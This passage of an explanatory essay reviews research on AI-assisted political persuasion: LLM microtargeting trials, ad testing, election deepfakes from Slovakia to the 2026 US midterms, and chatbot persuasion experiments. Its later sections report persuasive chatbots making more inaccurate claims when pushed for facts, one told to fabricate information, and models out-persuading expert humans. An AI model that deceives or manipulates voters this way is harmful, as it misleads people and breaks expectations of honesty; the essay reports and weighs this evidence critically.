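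A language model could make targeting more effective, because it can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of ads. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, then the most powerful publicly available model. Participants reported details about themselves, and GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people received a message tailored to their details, others a message tailored to false details, and others the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing who would read it. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points on average, the falsely tailored ones by 3.12 and the untargeted ones by 6.20.

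Suppose a campaign sends such messages to 100,000 people, and treat each point as one person in a hundred who changes sides (a simplification, since the experiment measured average support). Compared with silence, the tailored messages win 4,830 people. A newspaper could truthfully report that personalized AI propaganda had changed thousands of minds. But the campaign could have sent everyone the untargeted message and won 6,200. The added effect of targeting is the difference between the two:

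$$4{,}830 - 6{,}200 = -1{,}370$$

The campaign went to the trouble of collecting personal data and ended up with 1,370 fewer supporters.

The experiment does not show that targeting backfires, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time even if targeting made no difference (P = 0.226). It does make a large advantage for targeting unlikely, since a rough calculation from the same P value puts the highest plausible advantage at a little under one point.

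The untargeted message did significantly better than the targeted one on sanctions against China (11.94 points to 7.29) and support for NATO (8.37 to 5.62). On digital privacy and renewable energy, the differences could easily be due to chance. Messages that drew on nine personal details were no more persuasive than messages that drew on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what members of a group believe, or written for a stereotype that put real people off. They tested only one model and one way of prompting it, on a sample that leaned liberal, and they tailored messages by demographics and politics, not by personality.

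Simchon and colleagues tested targeting by personality and found a small advantage. British participants rated ten political ads for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5 and answered a questionnaire about their openness to experience. They gave slightly higher ratings to ads that suited their personality. The effect held for real Facebook ads and for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness. For ads rewritten by the older GPT-3, it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers estimate that with a perfect match instead of a typical mismatch, 2,490 more of every 100,000 viewers would rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale. They add that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

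That comparison is too generous to targeting. Giving an ad a slightly better rating doesn't mean a person has changed their vote, although Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a moderate correlation (0.41) between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. The comparison also used a poorly matched ad as the baseline instead of the ad that did best overall.

Later studies mostly follow the same pattern, in which matching looks effective when researchers ask people to rate ads, but much weaker when they measure opinions and include a strong generic message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz and others, participants rated AI-written ads as more effective if the ads suited their personality. When an iPhone ad was written for extraverts, participants were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone with each standard deviation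 of extraversion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) again found higher ratings for ads matched to openness, and pop-up warnings made no meaningful difference. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) measured changes in attitude and found that AI messages shifted them by 2.5 to 4 points whether or not the AI had tailored the messages, with no clear advantage for tailoring over one generic message.

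Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, designed the generic message more carefully. They asked a representative British sample to choose between climate messages with randomly varied parts, and combined the most popular parts into one message. They then tested it on a separate sample against messages that a model had assembled for each individual. The single message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52% and beat the tailored ones, except among people who already favored climate action.

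Sorace and colleagues also report a more worrying finding. Messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support by more than messages it predicted they would like raised it. They conclude that tailoring favors campaigns that try to turn people against something. They may be right, but tailored attacks would have to work better than the simpler option of sending everyone the one message that most people dislike.

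Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may tailor messages better, but a model that does so probably writes better generic messages too, so the advantage of tailoring may not grow. Chatbots may persuade people without profiling them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations packed with information persuaded most, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found effects on behavior as well as attitudes.

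### What campaigns gain by testing their ads

Campaigns can find a good single message by testing several ads on volunteers. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 such experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020. In them, 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaign organizations had tested 617 video ads on about 500,000 people. Swayable, the company that ran the tests, shared every experiment of the relevant kind, so campaigns could not hide their failures. (Several of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable.)

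In 2018, the average ad moved people's stated vote choice by 2.3 points, measured right after they watched. In 2020, the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidential level and 0.8 in the presidential race. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average, so ads that worked 50% better or worse than average were common. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten ads will on average be almost 80% more persuasive than a typical one, though tests must be accurate enough to identify it.

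Experts can't reliably tell which ads will succeed by looking at them. Research assistants coded each ad for features such as its tone, its emotional appeal and who delivered the message. Almost no feature consistently predicted success, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

To estimate the value of testing ads, Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that win one vote for every $200 they spend on untested advertising. Each new ad costs $15,000 to produce, and each test subject costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million gets 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. A campaign with $5 million gets 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it, a gain of 61%. The testing requires no information about anyone's personality. The simulation assumes that an ad's relative advantage in a survey carries over to real broadcasts, where all ads have weaker effects. Researchers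 have some indirect support for this assumption but have not tested it properly.

Hewitt and colleagues worry that experiments will increase the influence of money, because rich campaigns can afford more tests and then show the winning ad to more people. This danger is less dramatic than psychological manipulation, but the evidence for it is better.

### Whether restrictions on data prevented the harm

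Someone could argue that restrictions averted the harm from psychographic targeting, and that without them somebody might have perfected the method. Facebook began to limit apps' access to data about users' friends in April 2014, although Kogan's app kept collecting it during a grace period. Regulators in several countries investigated after the scandal.

The restrictions on data protected people's privacy, but a shortage of data does not explain why nobody has found a large effect on votes. In their experiments, Hackenburg and Margetts used details that participants had reported about themselves, and Simchon and colleagues measured personality with a questionnaire, the standard that predictions from likes try to match. Both teams therefore had better information about their participants than Cambridge Analytica had about most voters, yet the first found no detectable advantage from using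 it and the second found a small one.

The fear that psychographic targeting would let campaigns control elections was therefore probably a false alarm. This conclusion is less certain than the one about subliminal advertising, because matching ads to personality seems to have some effect and a small advantage could decide a very close race. But a campaign could gain at least as much by testing ten ads and running the best one.

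## Election deepfakes: whether fakes reached and changed voters

A campaign that tests its ads still has to persuade voters with arguments and, usually, real footage, whereas a forger could use a deepfake to show a candidate taking a bribe or quitting the race. To swing an election, the fake has to reach many voters, fool enough of them, and change whether or how they vote before anyone corrects it.

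### What people predicted

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes," who in late 2017 posted videos that mostly swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Discussion quickly turned to politics. In 2018, researchers began betting on whether a political deepfake would soon draw a mass audience. In 2019, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in an article that deepfakes threatened democracy and national security as well as privacy. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, traces much of the later research on detection to that article's examples about public figures. In June 2019, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, warned that deepfakes could disrupt entire campaigns, including the next presidential race.

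The 2020 election passed without such a disruption. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that similar fears go back more than a century. When photo retouching spread, people worried that forgers would use it to deceive the public. A 1912 bill, which died in the Senate, would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

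The warnings intensified before the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and said AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies." Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote bolder predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon." They also cite a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

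The Forum's forecast gave a date but didn't specify a measurable outcome or how large the harm would be. It was also a ranking, which can't be proved wrong in the way a prediction can, because some risk has to come first. People who later judged the forecasts therefore mostly tested a stronger claim, implied by many of the warnings, that a deepfake would change who won a national election.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, and Simon had published a similar argument with colleagues in 2023. They deserve credit for making their predictions early, but as a result, two of the main reviews of 2024 come from people checking their own forecasts.

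### Counting the fakes of 2024

WIRED journalists kept a public list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries. For each, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive people and, if so, how much a similar fake would have cost without AI.

The analysis found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and openly used an AI clone of his voice to read them to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect real ones from government retaliation.

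However, AI-made content can help a candidate without deceiving voters. In Indonesia, AI-made cartoons presented Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, as a likable figure, and he won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an artist could have drawn the cartoons for very little money.

They estimate that the maker of each of the 39 deceptive cases could also have produced something similar without AI, for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an image editor or a voice actor. Many people did make misleading media without AI, known as cheap fakes. Those of 2024 included a slowed-down speech that made Kamala Harris seem to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

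The News Literacy Project, an American group that catalogued false claims about the 2024 election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items, so AI accounted for an eighth of the two combined. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. AI's added effect is smaller than these figures imply if some of the people who used it would otherwise have made a cheap fake.

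These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. Journalists and fact-checkers see little of what circulates in private WhatsApp or Telegram groups, and they may overlook a fake about a candidate for a town council. They also make mistakes. WIRED's list, for example, included a video that turned out to show a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the list may have many gaps, but note that the German Marshall Fund's separate list, which starts in September 2023, has only 133 entries.

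Neither list comes close to measuring how much AI content there was. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an earlier study's estimate that AI made roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 presidential election. The 78 cases are better understood as the incidents that journalists found worth recording. They would probably include any single fake that swayed hundreds of thousands of voters, but they might omit thousands of small ones shared in private chats, whose combined effect can't be determined from the lists.

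### Attention and demand

OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 partly because making falsehoods easy to produce seemed dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan think this concern focuses on the supply of falsehoods and neglects the demand for them. People look for information that fits what they already believe, and they examine it less closely. A false story therefore does best among people who already agree with its message. They will accept a crude fake, while people who disagree are hard to convince even with a perfect one.

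AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but does not give their makers an audience. If forgers double the number of fakes and people spend the same total time looking at them, each fake gets half as much attention on average. In the formula for expected harm, the number of people reached barely rises, and the added effect per person is small because most of them had already made up their minds.

Data from Canada give this argument some support. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit around the April 28 vote. They ran detection software on every image and counted anything AI-made as a deepfake, including memes and artwork. The software flagged 5.9% of the images. In a test on posts from the same platforms, it had missed about 22% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images.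 Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate to about 6.6%.

On X, 7.9% of the images were flagged, but they received only 0.5% of the views, so the average flagged image drew less than a tenth as many views as the average unflagged one. Fakes that the researchers' software classed as politically harmful got 0.1% of all views. Most accounts that posted many fakes had few followers.

This study measured reach directly, which the lists from 2024 could not do, but it covered six days of public posts and no video. In an exception to the general pattern, realistic images that could pass for news photographs drew more views than most other kinds of political fake, though they were rare. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fakes rather than from the sheer number of fakes.

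To affect an election, a fake must also change how the people who see it vote. Simon and Altay argue that changing votes is hard with any tool, citing mostly evidence from ordinary campaigning. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that ads and personal contact in American general elections had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. A later experiment targeted 2 million persuadable voters with social media ads for eight months and found small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates.

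In the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, the average ad moved stated vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, which seems to conflict with an average effect of zero. The results probably differ because participants in those tests watched a whole ad and answered questions right afterwards, while voters in a field experiment may ignore the ad or forget it.

All of this supports a low estimate of deepfakes' effect on voters, but experiments on campaign ads are limited evidence of how voters would respond to a fake that passes for news. Voters recognize ads and discount them, whereas such a fake can present something new and alarming as fact.

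### Two hard cases: New Hampshire and Slovakia

The demand argument works best for fakes that flatter partisans. It explains less about a fake that gives a candidate's supporters a false reason to stay home. Those supporters don't want to believe it, but they may if it seems to come from someone they trust.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to create the audio, which the magician said took only 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. New Hampshire also charged him with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

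Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that a listener had to believe the president was calling personally to discourage voting. They are probably right that the technology added little in this case. The call's effect on turnout is unknown. Biden won the primary so easily that keeping a few hundred people home would not have visibly changed the result. Investigators could have learned more by comparing turnout among people on the call list with turnout among similar voters who got no call.

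Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023 is the one people most often cite as decided by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. The recording was hard to rebut because Slovak law imposes a period of silence on campaigns and the media just before a vote. Progressive Slovakia finished with about 18% of the vote, behind the populist party Smer with about 23%.

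To create that five-point gap on its own, the recording would have had to move about one voter in 40 from Progressive Slovakia directly to Smer. That is a 2.5-point shift across the whole electorate, including everyone who never heard it. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the higher average effect, from 2018, was 2.3 points among people who had just watched the ad. A fake scandal might work much better than an average ad, but it would also have to reach nearly everyone within two days.

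The recording therefore probably didn't decide who came first, though it may have changed some votes. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues say only that fake audio might have shifted voters toward Smer. Raza finds no documented case in 2024 of a deepfake video that decisively altered an election, and excludes the Slovak recording by limiting the claim to video, the format that most detection research addressed. That limit is fair in a criticism of the research, but fake audio can deceive voters as much as fake video can.

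The Slovak and New Hampshire fakes were both audio, and both came so close to the vote that a correction had little time to spread. Neither maker needed much content. If a deepfake decides an election, it will more likely be like these two than part of the large number of fakes that many people expected.

### Ireland, the Netherlands and Hungary

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. Krekó and colleagues write that it spread widely and caused significant confusion. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the video did not change the winner. It could still have taken several points off her large lead, and no one could tell from the result.

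In the Netherlands, which voted five days after Ireland, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page that posted AI-made images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans. Wilders apologized. Both his party and Timmermans's alliance lost seats, so the result doesn't show what effect the images had.

The Hungarian election of April 2026 was a much larger test. Fidesz, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, used AI-made images and video on a scale that, according to Krekó and colleagues, no other EU country had experienced. Some showed the horrors of war, which the party said the opposition would bring to Hungary. Others showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president. Pro-government media also circulated a fake, AI-written program for Magyar's Tisza party, with absurd promises such as an extra tax on pets.

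In late March the Political Capital Institute, a research organization in Budapest, interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone. Of these, 73% said they had come across AI-made content on social media. Among people who had encountered deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. The survey also found that 37% had at some point believed manipulated content was genuine.

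These answers show that the content reached people and suggest that it fooled many. The 37% figure could understate deception in the campaign, because people can't report a deception they never discovered, or overstate it, because "at some point" may cover fakes that had nothing to do with the election. Believing a fake also doesn't mean that someone changed their vote because of it.

Fidesz lost the election. Krekó and colleagues think its AI campaign was only partly successful because Hungarians dislike such methods (90% called their use in politics entirely unacceptable). They also mention a popular challenger who answered false claims directly, and voters who had grown tired of government disinformation. These explanations are plausible, but they were developed after the election, and the effect of the AI content can't be inferred from the defeat. Without it, Fidesz might have lost by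 more, or by less if the fakes drove voters away. Comparing voters who saw the content with those who didn't wouldn't isolate its effect either, because exposure varied with party, age and education.

Hungary does fit the argument about distribution. Cheaply made fakes reached a mass audience there, as people had feared, but the governing party, Fidesz, already had that audience through friendly media and did not need AI to find it. A tabloid about the supposed Tisza program went to every Hungarian household, even though a court had ruled against the claims. Social media platforms had stopped taking political ads, but advertisers still got some through and reposted them after each removal.

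### AI-made ads in the American midterms

American campaigns had started using AI for routine work well before 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered website text, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as AI-made, and the share rose over the period. Incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI than challengers'. None of the 505 flagged images from X that the researchers examined had a label or other disclosure.

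The figures for images may be too high. In a trial on 340 pictures, the researchers' image detector flagged about one in ten of those that an earlier study had classed as real. At that error rate, it could flag 6.1% of a collection that contained no AI images, so some of the 505 may have been photographs with nothing to disclose.

Paid advertising changed much faster. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers tracking American political ads had found 33 that used AI by May 2026, with spending of about $20 million. By early September they had found 164, with spending of almost $80 million. In October, Rogelberg (2026) reported a higher figure, $137 million, in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in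 the 2026 midterms*, cited a count of $187 million by the journalism institute Poynter, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The multiple of 3,000 is so large mainly because the starting point was so small, at most about $62,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. The $187 million total also covers much more than deepfakes, since the Wesleyan researchers include any ad they know was generated or enhanced with AI.

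Some deepfakes showed real candidates in invented scenes. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads that placed candidates in compromising situations. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity used AI in ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact reported that the ads had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. The same person can account for several impressions, so the ads reached fewer people than that, in a state with about 18 million registered voters. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and these ads ran months earlier.

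Disclosure became less common as the ads multiplied. In May, 48% of the ads carried an AI disclaimer, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By September the share had fallen to 31%, and Rogelberg reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers is one of the ways the Wesleyan researchers find AI ads. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, two of the project's directors, Ridout and Franz (2026), blame a patchwork of state laws. At least 29 states had restricted AI in campaign ads by 2026, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but there was no federal requirement. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between such laws and how much campaigns used AI,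 though candidates for federal office used it slightly less where a law applied.

It is not yet known whether the ads changed votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that their impact was yet to be seen. No randomized test of the ads appears to have been published, and without one, any claim that they did or didn't sway voters rests on weak evidence. Campaigns spend most where a race is close, so counting how many of the advertised candidates won would reveal very little about the ads' effect.

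Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulation that untested ads win one vote for every $200. At that rate, $187 million would win roughly 935,000 votes across the country. Ordinary ads would have won the same number, so the added effect of AI is only what an AI-made ad achieves beyond a conventional one with the same budget. A researcher could measure this difference by randomly assigning viewers to two versions of the same attack ad, one made with AI and the other with actors or stock footage. A third group could see a deepfake of the candidate without a disclaimer, to test how much the effect depends on deception.

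AI could also help campaigns without any fakery, by letting them test more ads. If it cuts the cost of a new ad from Hewitt and colleagues' figure of $15,000 to a few hundred dollars, a campaign might test 100 versions instead of ten. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 would be about 125% more persuasive than a typical ad, compared with almost 80% for the best of ten. This is speculative, but it doesn't require voters to be unusually easy to fool.

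### When real evidence passes for fake

Deepfakes can do harm without reaching anyone. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can claim that AI generated it. Researchers call this benefit to dishonest people the liar's dividend.

Some politicians have dismissed apparently real evidence as AI-generated. In 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. Robinson said the evidence was AI-generated, but PolitiFact recounts that an expert told a local television station this would be "nearly impossible." In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed a video of objects being thrown from the White House as AI after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a study of methods for detecting AI-made political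 video.

These cases show that politicians use the excuse, but not that voters accept it. Robinson lost heavily, but his defeat doesn't show how many people believed him. Experimenters could test whether the excuse works by showing people a genuine scandal, with or without the politician's claim that AI generated the evidence, and comparing how many in each group believe it.

A low count of deepfakes is no evidence against this harm, because the excuse that a real recording is fake depends on how common people think fakes are. In a Marist poll of March 2026, reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Warnings may therefore contribute to the problem, and Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI in elections could reduce trust in democracy. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are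 more likely to damage trust in elections and the media than to hurt any one candidate. Both could be true, and a survey showing lower trust would not establish whether the cause was warnings, deepfakes, or something older, such as politicians lying without the help of technology.

### What was wrong and what was early

The forecast that a deepfake would decide a major national election in 2020 or 2024 was wrong. Forgers could already deceive people for a few hundred dollars, but they struggled to reach anyone who did not already agree with them. Forecasters had mistakenly treated the difficulty of making a convincing fake as the main obstacle. The warnings about 2024 look mostly like a false alarm, although some people credit the preparations they prompted with preventing the harm.

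The mistake harmed research. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting specific kinds of deepfake and found that 71% dealt with video of public figures, while only one paper dealt mainly with sexual deepfakes made by the victims' peers. The search terms probably missed some work by security researchers, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

Forecasts that AI-made content would become a normal part of campaigning were premature. American campaigns spent almost nothing to promote it in 2024, but $187 million in 2026. Many of the early warnings were about anonymous forgers or foreign agents, while the heaviest known users in 2026 were parties and political groups with money and an existing audience. The warnings proved wrong in 2024 because distribution was limited, and that limit applies much less to these groups.

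George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A deepfake could decide a race that close, but so could a leaflet or an hour of rain. Over enough elections, a fake will probably tip one somewhere, even if the average effect stays tiny, so forecasters should keep the probability of serious harm above zero. But rather than forecast whether a fake will change who wins, they should predict how many points it moves among the people it reaches, compared with a cheap fake or an honest attack ad. Chatbots that argue with voters one at a time need a separate estimate because they persuade in a different way.

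## Persuasive chatbots and biology help: whether trial results carry over to the world

Chatbots that argue with voters one at a time have changed opinions in several large experiments, usually by more than campaign ads do. To predict their effect on an election, forecasters have to estimate how much of that change would carry over outside an experiment. Researchers in other fields have measured how much effects shrink outside experiments, and some of the clearest figures come from studies of reminder letters and simplified forms.

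### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how an organization presents a choice, for example through a plainer form or a well-timed reminder, but leaves people's options and financial incentives almost untouched. In the 2010s many governments set up "nudge units" to apply research on nudges. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared 126 trials by two of the largest American units, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what its designers wanted, such as enrolling in a savings plan, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

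DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government results to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to the messiness of real offices. Some of the gap also comes from the kinds of nudge used, since academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government units. A trial that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 6.3 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials will find nothing statistically significant. On these figures, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to count as significant, so the few trials that do find a significant benefit will, by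 chance, have overstated the effect at least threefold. If researchers publish only those trials, readers will see a large effect that later trials can't reproduce. The 2020 version estimated that only about one in ten trials without a significant result were published.

So most of the effect that seemed to disappear when governments used nudges probably never existed. The comparison is limited because the government units did not repeat the academics' nudges and rarely used one of the most powerful kinds, changing what happens to people who do nothing.

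DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the government units was 4 points, almost three times the actual figure. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median forecast of 1.95 points. They had presumably seen many nudges fail, while other forecasters were more likely to know the published successes.

### Campaigns outside the survey

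Political messages can have smaller effects in the field than in survey experiments, even when researchers publish every result. In survey experiments, researchers measure opinions right after people see the message, as in the ad tests that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed. They also pay people for their attention and show them no opposing message. They average only over people who saw the message, while a field experiment usually averages over everyone the campaign tried to reach, including those who threw the leaflet away.

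Simon and Altay's zero estimate for campaign contact comes from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments with an organization that sends canvassers to voters' doors. These experiments increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

Campaigns that contacted voters long before a general election and measured opinions right away often found an effect, but it faded before election day. The same methods used close to the election usually had no effect, even at first. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters have heard all the arguments they want to remember, and most fall back on their party. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label.

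Critics of field experiments reply that the doses are too small. One pollster compared the method to feeding people a single potato chip and checking whether their health had changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), the turnout study that Simon and Altay cite, tested a far larger dose. Before the 2020 presidential election, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen group of voters and showed the rest an average of 754 each.

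The ads changed overall turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. They seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among people who leaned toward Trump. Because ballots are secret, the voter records could not show whether anyone switched candidates. In a smaller randomized experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead measured the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct and found that the ads had little effect on it.

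### The chatbot experiments of 2025

On December 4, 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots campaigned for real candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support. About a third of that shift remained a month later.

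The chatbots moved opponents more than people who already agreed with them. One of the researchers told Polskie Radio that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The study said these effects were roughly four times those of video ads in earlier experiments. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from ads. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to an AFP report in The Star (2025). The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. That fits Kalla and Broockman's findings, since a ballot measure has no party label.

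A second study, in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covers 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained a month later.

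Personalization added only 0.43 points on average. Training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people most, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

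The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. Inaccurate claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

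Selective publication is less of a worry here than with nudges, because the British researchers registered their plans in advance and had samples large enough to measure small effects. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two American experiments on immigration and schools, found that a six-turn conversation was not clearly more persuasive than one generic message, although the design could have detected a difference of 2 points. The models, issues and country all differed from those in the British study, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

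### Why the chatbots beat the ads

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against people who persuade competitively or professionally. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still won by 4.6 points. The debaters did not improve significantly after coaching with the model that had beaten them. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

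The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A 30-second ad is at an even greater disadvantage because it has room for only a handful of claims.

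Part of the gap between chatbots and ads comes from what researchers compared. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a 14-minute film might also persuade voters more than a short ad does, if a campaign could get them to watch it. The largest effects were also on policy issues. For American presidential candidates, the fairer comparison is between the 2 to 3 points in the *Nature* study and the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for the average presidential ad in 2020. Chatbots still have a large advantage in that comparison, but a much less surprising one.

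Most of the effect fades with time. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points. The lasting effect is still some evidence that the AI changed people's views, because participants who were only trying to please the researchers would probably not have kept pretending for months.

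The same study measured one action as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1, neither effect was detectable. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because real money changed hands, but the study was still online, with recruited participants and very small stakes.

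### Who would choose to talk

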